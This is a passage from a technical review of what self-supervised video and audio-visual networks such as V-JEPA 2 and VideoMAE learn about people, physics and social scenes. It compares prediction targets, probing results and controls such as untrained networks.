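Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2016), in *Generating Videos with Scene Dynamics*, trained a network, the generator, to turn a single photograph into 32 frames of video, a little over a second. A second network learned to distinguish real clips from generated ones, and the generator was trained to produce clips that the second network classified as real. A penalty kept the first generated frame close to the photograph.

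The researchers then looked at which image regions most activated units in the part of the generator that processes the photograph. One unit responded to people and another to train tracks, which don't move but show where a train will go. The researchers noted that some units responded to objects that are sources of motion, though not all units had a meaning.

This is thin evidence for a person detector. Vondrick and colleagues displayed two units, and they neither counted the rest nor compared them with units in an untrained network. They had also built the distinction between moving and still things into the generator, which composes each clip from two streams:

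video = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Here f is a moving foreground, b is a still background, and the mask m sets how much of each appears at every pixel and moment.

The generated motion was often plausible but rarely matched what happened next in the real video. People on beaches and golf courses often appeared as blobs. After fine-tuning to recognise human actions, the second network reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 36.7% when it started from random weights and 91.4% for a network pretrained on ImageNet labels.

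### Blur and background

A network can easily predict a static background by copying it from earlier frames. Most of the remaining error comes from things that move, so the network can reduce its loss by recognising them. But if the loss compares pixels, the network can also reduce it by making blurry predictions.

Take a woman in a doorway who, like the man in the earlier example, is equally likely to step left or right. She covers A pixels, and each differs by 1 from the wall behind her. The network can make three kinds of prediction:

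- *She steps left.* Half of the time this is exactly right. Otherwise A pixels show her where she isn't and A pixels fail to show her where she is, so the average squared error is A.
- *She disappears.* The error is always A.
- *A half-transparent woman appears on both sides.* Each of the 2A pixels is off by 0.5, so the error is 2A × 0.25 = 0.5A.

Suppose a person in front of a blank wall is equally likely to move to any of three separate places. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint copy of her in all three. Minimizing absolute error instead produces an empty wall, because each place is empty in two of the three futures. Vondrick and colleagues observed that earlier predictors became blurry when they extrapolated many frames.

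Their own generator avoids ghosts because a network trained on real clips can learn to reject them. But the training target rewards the generator for modeling how people typically move, and nothing in it rewards choosing the side this woman will actually take.

Pixel error also weights each thing in the frame by its area. If grass covers half of the frame, predicting its texture slightly better may lower the loss as much as predicting a distant person far better.

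### Predicting an encoding instead of pixels

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a widely studied latent-prediction system from Meta. Training has four steps.

1. *Mask.* The system cuts a clip into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and two frames, and removes some of them.
2. *Encode.* An encoder turns each remaining block into a list of numbers that also reflects the blocks around it.
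3. *Predict.* A second network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the encoding of each missing block.
4. *Compare.* A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct encodings. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and correct encodings of the missing blocks:

   L = ‖P(E(x), positions) − E′(y)‖₁

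Here x is the masked clip, y the complete one, E the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the copy, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's. If the encoder gave every block the same encoding, the loss would be zero even though the network had learned nothing. The copy is there to prevent this, since training doesn't adjust it directly to make prediction easier.

Assran and colleagues argue that this lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and focus on things like the path of a moving object. In the doorway example, the encoding could include the fact that a woman is walking but omit the side she chooses. The prediction would then be right whichever side she chose, but the encoding would lack what may be the most informative thing about her.

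The comparison models are VideoMAE, which also hides blocks of video but reconstructs their pixels, and video diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from clips.

The researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video that often shows people. More than half of the training samples came from three collections: people handling objects, people performing named actions, and tutorials. The researchers also selected general YouTube videos by their similarity to collections of human actions. If V-JEPA 2 represents people well, the choice of videos may explain this as much as the prediction target does.

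### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers test infants' knowledge of physics by showing them events that shouldn't happen, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Longer looking counts as a sign of surprise. This method is called violation of expectation, and Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied it to the original V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They gave the model the first frames of a video, had it predict the encodings of the next ones, and measured how far its predictions were from the actual encodings. This prediction error stands in for surprise. Each test pairs a possible video with an impossible one, and the model passes if its error is larger on the impossible one.

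V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAE's successor, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. For every model, the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each physical property, which inflates the results somewhat.

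The untrained networks are an important control because some benchmarks contain low-level cues. On GRASP's test of whether objects need support, untrained networks scored 58.4% on average and a V-JEPA model scored 98.1%. The same model did not score significantly higher than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. If so, this also matters for representing people, since much of what people do is make objects interact.

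The choice of training videos affected the result more than the masking method. V-JEPA was still over 70% accurate on every property considered after training on only 128 hours of distinct tutorial videos, but it performed almost at chance after training on the slightly larger collection of videos of people handling objects. Hiding random parts of the video instead of large blocks lowered the average score by only about 5 points.

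V-JEPA usually trains by filling in a region of the picture that is hidden for the whole clip, and the researchers have it predict future frames only for these tests. When they also hid the last quarter of each clip during training, performance on IntPhys seemed to get slightly worse. Learning to fill in gaps in video evidently teaches a model much of what these tests measure.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without core knowledge, innate systems that some psychologists think infants have. This conclusion resembles the objection to Ullman and colleagues' claim that learning about hands requires a built-in bias. But core knowledge is also supposed to include a system for agents, and none of the properties tested involves agents.

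### Where the surprise occurs

A model can score correctly on a video of an impossible event for reasons unrelated to that event. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* compares the usual measure, which averages the error over the whole picture, with the error only at the place and time of the violation. If a ball vanishes in one corner, a model that expects it to persist should have a larger error in that corner.

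The clearest test used a small V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on infants' head-camera video. The local and whole-picture measures were both right on 47 of 150 pairs and both wrong on 60. They disagreed on the other 43 (28.7%), with only the local measure right on 24 and only the whole-picture measure right on 19. The model therefore passed 66 pairs by the whole-picture measure, which is the usual one, but 19 of those had no supporting evidence at the violation itself.

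Larger models did better under the local measure. On tests of whether objects follow continuous paths, a model trained on SAYCam fell from about 80% to 54%, while the large original V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%. The finding therefore undermines some scores for small models more than it undermines Garrido and colleagues' main result. Still, a test of surprise at a person's behaviour should check where the error occurs. If a woman walks past the cup she was reaching for, the extra error might come from the changed background behind her.

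### How the networks encode movement

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2 to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but smaller ones did not show it reliably.

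The researchers generated videos of a single ball with a known speed and direction. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the same depth as the jump. To measure how widely the network spreads this information, the researchers trained a probe, removed the direction the probe used from the network's activity, as in amnesic probing, and repeated this until new probes failed. This took about 40 to 50 rounds for the ball's direction of motion and about 20 for the difference between possible and impossible videos.

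Changing the encoded movement was just as demanding. Steering along one probe's direction left the decoded movement more than 80 degrees from the intended angle, while steering along all the probes' directions brought the error below half a degree. The researchers judged success by what they could decode afterwards. They did not judge it by whether the model predicted a different future, so the experiment shows how the information is arranged but not how the network uses it.

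The codes for direction and for impossible events hardly overlapped, no more than random ones would. A simulator in a video game would store the ball's velocity once and use it for every purpose, but V-JEPA 2 seems to build separate codes for separate tasks. Both still depend on attention between nearby positions and moments. The researchers suppressed this local attention in the layers around the jump, using several settings:

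| Attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Naming objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby moments and positions, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

R² is the share of variation that a probe explains. Suppressing this attention had little effect on object recognition, so it didn't just damage the network in general. But the setting that most impaired performance on direction was not the one that most impaired judgments of impossible events, so the two tasks depend on this attention differently.

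These results come mainly from videos of a rolling ball, and diffusion models may work differently. But if a video model similarly spreads a walker's direction over dozens of dimensions, inspecting single units could miss it entirely.

### Does it matter whether the target is latent?

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared latent prediction, pixel reconstruction and diffusion using trained probes rather than measures of surprise. The most powerful probe uses attention to combine information across the clip. It was tested on IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes than the original IntPhys, and on Minimal Video Pairs, in which two similar videos require opposite answers.

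| Model | Target | Minimal Video Pairs | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Encodings | 95.0% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Encodings | 94.4% | 66.0% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | Removing noise | 83.0% | 48.4% |

On the pairs, a model must get both videos right, so random guessing scores 25%. On IntPhys 2, it must rank both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six.

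Latent prediction has no clear lead. VideoMAE's advantage on IntPhys 2 amounts to about four of the 51 test scenes, so it may be noise. But the pixel models contain much of the information that Garrido and colleagues' test failed to find in one of them. Their surprise test uses the model's own predictions, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples which parts of the model's activity to use. No model exceeded about 50% on the pairs with simple linear probes, so most of this information is hard to read.

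### Telling pretence from action

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage for latent prediction. They compared two V-JEPA models with VideoMAE-v2 and VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching video with text. They froze the four models' encoders, which were about the same size, and tested them with identical probes.

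A test of pretended and failed actions comes closer to human behaviour than tests of impossible events do. It used 1,992 videos in 22 classes, such as pretending to pick something up. The hand moves much as it would in the real action. The V-JEPA models did better than VideoMAE-v2 on almost every class. The gap was wider when the only clue was a small detail, such as an empty grasp or water that doesn't flow. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs pixels, uses its capacity for texture and colour instead of such details.

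Pretending involves an intention, but classifying these videos doesn't require representing one. A person who pretends to pick up a cup leaves it on the table, and so does a person who tries and fails. The probe can classify the videos by whether the hand touched the cup and the cup moved. It was also trained on human labels, so the result doesn't show that V-JEPA separates pretence from action by itself.

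Another test played videos backwards, so that pushing something to the right looked like pulling it to the left. Each model's score was the share of its changed answers that switched to the opposite action, multiplied by how much reversal changed its encoding. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAE-v2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. Alrasheed and colleagues say this is because V-JEPA hides future blocks in training. Garrido and colleagues' account of the masking makes this doubtful, but the result doesn't depend on that explanation.

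The models also differed in training data, resolution and clip length. The original V-JEPA came close to V-JEPA 2 after training on about a tenth as much data, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The ranking also held on a second set of videos, filmed in kitchens, for the tests that the researchers could repeat there.

### Video generators and small differences

A box near the edge of a desk may stay put, but fall if it is placed a few millimetres further out. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of nearly identical pictures like these to test 11 models that generate video. Each model generated a video of what happens next from each picture, and two other AI models judged the outcomes. A model solved a pair only if both of its videos ended correctly.

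The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, below the 25% that guessing would give. The models did worse than guessing mainly because they usually generated the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one mistake. This happened in 72% of the real-world pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. Videos with an unclear outcome also counted as wrong. Larger and newer models were hardly better.

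A model might solve some pairs because its answer changes with any small change to the picture. To check for this, Luo and colleagues also moved the objects by the same distance without crossing the boundary. The video models changed their predicted outcome about as often in these cases as when the true outcome changed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answers in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the boundary and 15% of those that didn't, so the picture contains enough information. When the researchers stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best video model solved 73.7% of the pairs, so choosing the right future was a bigger problem than drawing it.

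Luo and colleagues conclude that video world models fail to learn the state of the world, but they examined only what the models generate, not their internal activity. The models might encode the box's position internally without using it to choose the outcome. All 11 models also generate pixels, so the test provides little evidence about V-JEPA. But it shows that a lifelike video of a person is poor evidence that a model has inferred what that person will do.

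### Human judgements of social scenes

People can usually tell from a three-second clip whether two others are comforting each other or competing. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested whether video models group such scenes the way people do. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, focusing on what the people were doing. This produced 49,484 judgements about 250 clips. They used the judgements to calculate how similar each pair of clips was to people, then compared this with how similar a model's encodings of the two clips were.

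| Source of the similarities | Match with people (R²) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, small | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, large | 0.086 |
| X3D-M, the best video model without extra training | 0.124 |
| A language model given one-sentence captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, small, after training on human judgements | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2, after training on human judgements | 0.172 |
| Estimated limit set by disagreement among people | 0.213 |

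None of the 14 vision models without extra training matched people as well as the captions did, even though the participants never read a caption. The V-JEPA models may still contain social information, because the participants were told to attend to the people, while a model's similarity score also reflects the room, the lighting and everything else it encodes.

The extra training used a loss similar to the one Wang and Gupta used for tracked patches, but chose which clips should have closer encodings based on human judgements. A second term brought the overall pattern of distances closer to the human one. The researchers tested the model on 50 clips not used in this training. As a control, they trained it in the same way on similarities computed from the captions. That version reached only 0.123, so the human judgements added something the captions did not.

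Training on human judgements also helped with animations of two moving shapes that had no faces or bodies. A probe trained to classify the shapes' interactions was right 55% of the time with the original small V-JEPA 2.1 and 81% of the time after this training, close to the 83% agreement among people. The model's attention maps had tended to centre on one spot, such as a torso, but after the training they spread to both people, their hands and the direction of their gaze.

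Garcia and Isik interpret this as the training making existing social information usable, since it changed less than 2% of the model's weights. But a small change can still add information. The 55% is a better measure of what video prediction provides by itself, and it suggests that a simple probe can recover little information about social interactions from V-JEPA 2.1 when no bodies are visible.

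### Pose and facing direction

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, asked what the models might be missing. They used 250 three-second clips of pairs of people, with human ratings of how far apart the two were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating and whether they were physically acting together. An automatic system estimated the 3D positions of 45 joints on each person. A simple regression on these positions predicted the ratings better than most of the more than 350 image and video networks in the comparison. It beat 99% of them on whether people faced each other and 76% on whether they were communicating.

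Twelve numbers giving each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions worked almost as well. Removing depth lowered the correlation with the ratings by 0.29 on average. In a flat image, two people who seem to face each other may be standing several metres apart in depth.

Networks whose activity predicted these 12 numbers better also tended to match the social ratings better. The correlation was 0.66 for ratings of whether people faced each other and 0.52 for ratings of whether they were communicating. Adding the 12 numbers to a network's features improved its predictions of the facing ratings in 99% of cases.

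Qin and Isik conclude that most vision networks lack explicit information about pose in three dimensions. The network that estimates the joints must encode pose in some form, because its output depends on pose, yet its internal features did worse than the average vision network. A network can therefore encode pose without making it explicit enough for a simple regression to find.

More flexible probes can recover gaze direction and head pose. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested such probes on frozen image networks, which had not been trained to predict video. DINOv3's features explained 79% of the variation in gaze direction in pictures of faces, with an average error of about 3 degrees. For head pose, a probe that could focus on the relevant parts of the image raised the older DINOv2's score from 0.53 to 0.89. A network can therefore learn about gaze and head pose without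 predicting future frames, so a study that finds either in a video model would need an image model as a baseline. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions will require more than position and facing direction.

### Looking for people inside video predictors

Most research on the internal representations of video predictors concerns physics, and few studies directly examine how these models represent people. Tests of whether models predict that agents will pursue goals usually use simple animations and check the models' predictions rather than search for features inside the models.

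*Human-JEPA* (2026) describes a version of V-JEPA 2.1 trained further on videos of people. With its weights frozen, it scored higher on probes for pose and identity than the comparison models, including the V-JEPA 2.1 model it started from. General video prediction therefore leaves room for improvement on both. The further training reduced accuracy at recognising general actions from 54.7% to 51.8%.

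*V-JEPA Hand* (2026) shows pictures of V-JEPA 2.1's features in which hands and forearms form coherent regions, distinct from the objects they hold. But the pictures were made after the network was further trained to track hands in three dimensions, so they are weak evidence about what it had learned from predicting video.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) comes closest to a search for person features. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 32 out of 16,384 for each block of video. Tjitrahardja trained one on V-JEPA 2's activity for 5,000 clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, some of which show an object changing state. A linear probe detected these changes slightly better from the autoencoder's features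 than from the original activity, scoring 0.751 compared with 0.702 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Tjitrahardja then examined the ten features that increased most around the moment of change. Five received tentative descriptions, including an object being repositioned by hand and a hand applying force, but each description rests on only five clips. The time at which the features peaked also correlated only weakly with the moment of change (at most 0.15). The features may respond to hands near objects in general rather than to what the hands are doing.

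## Comparing the targets, and the controls they need

Video predictors such as V-JEPA 2 differ from the sound and motion networks in size, design and training data, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results comes from the target. Owens and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, having run the same tests on a dozen older networks, most close in design to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Two of the targets need only photographs. In colourisation, a network predicts a photograph's colours from a black-and-white copy. In patch position, it predicts where one piece of a photograph lies relative to another.

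| What the network learned to predict | Object detectors, out of 256 units | People (average precision) | 20 kinds of object (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for objects (ImageNet) | no count | 91% | 65.6% |
| Human labels for scenes | 117 | 90% | 63.2% |
| Sound | 91 | 85% | 45.8% |
| Which pixels move together | no count | 82% | 40.8% |
| Colours | no count | 81% | 48.3% |
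| A tracked patch | 72, mostly grass and water | 78% | 42.2% |
| Patch position | no count | 78% | 46.7% |
| Visual texture | very few | 74% | 37.5% |
| Nothing (weights set by clustering) | no count | 70% | 34.8% |
| Camera movement | 27 | 69% | 31.1% |

A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of photographs that contain the object, which is about 40% for people in this collection, PASCAL VOC 2007. Every network did much better than that, including the one with no prediction task, which scored 70%. Compared with that network, predicting sound added 15 points, motion masks 12, colourisation 11, tracking and patch position 8 each, and texture 4. Predicting camera movement added nothing. Human labels for objects added 21 points.

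Sound and motion masks do better on people than their averages suggest. Colourisation beats sound by 2.5 points on average over the 20 kinds of object, but trails it by 4 on people. Motion masks do slightly worse than tracking on average, but 4 points better on people. This fits the targets, since people talk and move. But the sound and motion-mask networks learned from videos with many people in them, while the colourisation and patch-position networks learned from ImageNet photographs. The texture network is the best check on this, because it learned from the same home videos as the sound network. It scored 11 points lower than the sound network on people.

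The ranking of the targets also depends on the test. When Owens and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks to locate objects, the network first trained on tracking reached a mean average precision of 47.4%, compared with 46.6% for patch position and 44.1% for sound. A network that started from random weights reached 41.3%. Fine-tuning changes a network considerably, so this test is weaker evidence of what a network learned from its original target.

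### Why counts differ more than scores

The sound network has more than three times as many detectors as the camera-movement network, but its person score is only 16 points higher. This is partly because the count covers all objects, so detectors for waterfalls raise the count without helping to find people. Even for a single kind of object, though, counts would probably vary more than scores.

One reason is the cut-off, which counts a unit as a person detector only if people appear in at least 36 of its top 60 images. If one network has many units just above the cut-off and another has many just below it, their counts differ greatly, even though the two sets of units would be about equally useful to a classifier.

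A classifier can also combine thousands of weak signals. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a scene classifier after randomly rotating the layer below them. Rotation destroys most detectors, but the retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for one retrained without the rotation.

To test how much of the information single units carry, Owens and colleagues also gave classifiers only the strongest response of each of the 256 units. The patch-position network's mean average precision fell from 46.7% to 27.7%, while the sound network's fell only from 45.8% to 36.7%. Many units in the patch-position network responded to a place in the picture, such as the upper left corner, which helps with its training task. The patch-position network had as much usable information about objects as the sound network, but less of it was available without the location of each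 unit's response.

The number of detectors also depends on which pictures researchers use to inspect the units. On photographs from two standard collections, the sound network had 67 detectors and the tracking network had 61, so the gap between them shrank from 19 to 6. Most of the tracking network's detectors were still for things like grass and plants. The kinds of object a network detects are therefore better evidence about its target than the number of detectors.

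### Many textures, few objects

Network dissection uses a different criterion but gives similar results. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 12 self-supervised networks, 11 of them based on AlexNet, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained on scenes labeled by humans had detectors for more distinct concepts than any of the self-supervised networks.

The target's influence is clearest in the detectors a network lacks. The colourisation network, which receives pictures without colour, had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising textures may be enough for colourisation and tracking. A network they trained to caption photographs developed many object detectors. Recognising objects evidently helps more with captioning than with most self-supervised targets.

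The number of texture detectors is less certain than the number of object detectors. When people checked the method's labels for the top layer of two classifiers, they accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

Training settings also affect the number and type of detectors. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, a scene classifier had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, though its accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. The sound network used batch normalisation, so its 91 detectors may understate the effect of its target. Tripling the units in the top layer produced many more distinct detectors with about the same accuracy.

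Different random starting weights made little difference to the number of detectors, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between two targets. But for a fair comparison, the models need the same number of units, the same training settings, and a similar overall design.

### Face units without training

A more basic challenge is that some units respond to faces before a network has learned anything. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They looked for units in the top convolutional layer that responded more to faces than to the other pictures, counting each position in each feature map as a separate unit (43,264 in all).

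About 250 of these, or 0.6%, preferred faces. At Baek and colleagues' significance threshold of 0.001, about 43 would pass by chance if none had a real preference. The face units responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not just detecting eyes or skin texture. They also responded to faces from other collections. A classifier using 465 face units could distinguish faces from the other pictures about as well as one using the whole layer.

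Baek and colleagues attribute the face-selective units in untrained networks to the simple layout of a face, which random combinations of filters can sometimes match. They also found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, more often for things with a simple, distinctive shape. If random weights can produce a face unit, finding one in a trained network doesn't show that the prediction target created it.

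Later tests suggest that these units are much weaker than those in trained networks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained on unlabelled photographs. In one upper layer, 14.6% of the untrained network's units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. The untrained units' preferences were also about half as strong, and they did not carry over to a second set of pictures, which was in colour and showed more varied objects. Baek and colleagues' new sets contained only faces, which may explain the disagreement, because a unit that responds to any pale oval could pass their test and fail on more varied objects.

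*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports a stricter search. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to each of the other categories separately, by a margin that would occur by chance about seven times in a trillion tests. The researchers then checked the units on independent pictures and found category-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

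Even a strict threshold doesn't help if the pictures are too similar or too few. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that studies of the brain's face areas use such a narrow selection of objects that the apparent preference for faces may be an artefact. Likewise, a network unit that prefers faces to chairs and flowers might respond just as strongly to untested objects such as clocks or electrical sockets.

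Baek and colleagues' own training experiment gives another reason not to rely on counts of face units. They trained AlexNet to classify ImageNet photographs with some face pictures added. Afterwards it had fewer face units than the untrained network, but the remaining units were more selective and the network detected faces better. The added faces came from the study's own collection, which may exaggerate the improvement.

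Other interpretability methods share the problem with counting units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. For person detectors, one alternative is that they result from random weights and the choice of pictures. Owens and colleagues did not report a count for an untrained network, so some of their 91 detectors might have appeared without training. The untrained network in Arandjelović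 and Zisserman's check, which covered only 1 of 34 action classes, suggests there would be few.

### Face and body units from photographs alone

Strong face detectors may require training but not sound or movement. The trained network that Prince and colleagues used learned only from the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. Its training method, Barlow Twins, makes two altered versions of each photograph. It rewards the network for encoding the two versions similarly and for making the numbers in each encoding as independent of one another as possible. Prince and colleagues treat it as a form of contrastive learning because the encodings also distinguish one photograph from another.

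The statistical test that brain researchers use to find face areas identified separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. These groups were larger and more selective in deeper layers. A second contrastive method gave similar results, though with fewer body units.

To test whether the units mattered, Prince and colleagues added a classifier that sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among its top five guesses 61.5% of the time. They then switched off all the face units throughout the network. In the ten categories where accuracy fell most, it fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When they switched off the scene units instead, accuracy in those ten categories rose by 2.4 points. They used separate photographs to choose the categories and to measure the loss, so the selection did not inflate the result. Switching off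 random groups of the same number of units did not harm some categories much more than others.

This is stronger evidence than a detector count, because it shows that recognition depends on the units. But it doesn't show that the units detect only human faces. The worst-affected categories included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. ImageNet has no category for people's faces, so the experiment did not directly measure the effect on recognising people. The researchers trained the classifier on human labels, so the accuracy loss measures how much the units matter for classification, not for the original contrastive task.

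The result shows that a network can develop face units without sound or movement. The target still matters, because telling photographs apart is itself a target, and it rewards a network for representing whatever makes a picture distinctive. Prince and colleagues suggest that faces and bodies are particularly distinctive. They are less useful for predicting camera movement or texture, and networks trained on those targets scored much lower on people. To test whether sound adds anything, researchers could train a contrastive network on the same home-video frames as the sound network and compare the two. They could also switch off the sound network's person detectors and check whether it becomes worse at predicting speech but not at predicting wind.

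### The training data

Changing the training data can change which detectors a network develops, even when the target stays the same. Owens and colleagues retrained their sound network on one frame from each of 962,892 AudioSet videos. It again developed many units for human faces, but also many for musical instruments, which they had not found in the network trained on Flickr videos. They think this is because so many of AudioSet's categories concern music.

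The choice of target affected overall recognition more than this change of data did. Moving from Flickr to AudioSet raised the sound network's mean average precision on the 20 kinds of object by 1.7 points, while replacing sound with texture lowered it by 8.3. But both video collections contain plenty of people, so the comparison can't show what a network would learn from predicting sound in videos of empty streets and wildlife.

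Removing faces from the training data weakens face units, as it did with Le and colleagues' unit. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces. Its face units became less selective than those of an untrained network, and it became worse at detecting faces. Training on other images can apparently erase the weak face preferences that random weights produce.

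Retraining on new data and labels can also repurpose existing units. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to classify ImageNet objects and retrained it to classify scenes. In the top layer, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. Among the rest, a unit that had detected white dogs began to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units began to detect horses and cows, which are common in pictures of pastures. The experiment changed the photographs and the labels together, so it can't separate their effects.

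More pictures of people don't always produce better representations of faces. Prince and colleagues trained another AlexNet to tell 3,372 people apart by their faces, then used its activity to predict how strongly a face-selective area of the human brain responds to different pictures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual responses, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the contrastive network, which had trained on photographs of all kinds of things. A network may need to see other things to learn to distinguish faces from them.

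To separate the effects of data and target, researchers could train networks on the same frames with different targets, then repeat the training on frames without people. If the person units appeared only in networks trained on frames with people, and were more common with sound than with other targets, both the data and the target would have contributed to them.

### Are single neurons worth counting?

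Comparing counts makes sense only if single units are meaningful, a point researchers disputed in late 2026. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He notes that these shares depend on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one includes, and he calls his overall argument a working hypothesis.

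Cammarata's work on image networks is more relevant to detector counts. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. He could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. If design can have such a large effect, a low detector count in a network from 2015 may reflect its design as much as its prediction target.

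He also found that smaller networks use broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. For example, a small network may have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Similarly, a network with one unit for people may detect them as reliably as a network with separate units for babies, adults and crowds, despite having a third as many person detectors.

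In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its specialised parts raised its loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, but argue that a neuron's strongest activations usually have few functions and that the model depends most on those activations.

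inneratom-ai objects that these figures come from a single model and leave out a part that is always active. Including that part raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. The reply doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which its writers plan to do separately.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest a middle position. Shone and Dunlap found that facts depend on many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This resembles the gap between counts and scores in image networks. In both cases, a single unit can be a real detector even though a combination of many units detects better.

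The new evidence makes it more reasonable to study individual units closely, but most of it concerns language models, so it doesn't show that the person units in the sound network are good detectors. The number of person units is still a poor measure for comparing targets. A better comparison would measure how accurately each network's best person unit finds people in new pictures, and what the network can no longer do when that unit is removed.

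### What each target still needs

The last column of this table gives the control that would do most to show whether the target itself is responsible for the finding.

| Target | What it rewards | What researchers found | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of a still frame | Recognising things that tend to make different sounds | 91 object detectors, many for adults, babies and crowds; 85% on people | A contrastive network trained on the same frames |
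| Whether a frame and a sound match | Recognising which things go with which sounds | Units for babies, adults and crowds | A count of person units in an untrained network |
| Whether sound and movement are in time | Comparing movement with sound | Strong responses to faces and moving mouths | A count of responses to faces, compared with a network trained on random pairs |
| Camera movement | Matching fixed points between frames | 27 object detectors; 69% on people | Training on footage with many people |
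| A tracked patch | Telling individual things apart | 72 object detectors, mostly for grass and water; 78% on people | Training on the same videos as the sound network |
| Which pixels move together | Recognising things that tend to move | 82% on people; good recognition of actions | A different target trained on the same frames |
| Future or missing video | Predicting how things move and change | A person unit in one video generator; social information that simple probes recover poorly | Untrained and still-image networks given the same tests for people |
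| Colours of a photograph | Recognising materials and textures with typical colours | Detectors for heads, but mostly for textures; 81% on people | Training on the same home videos as the sound network |
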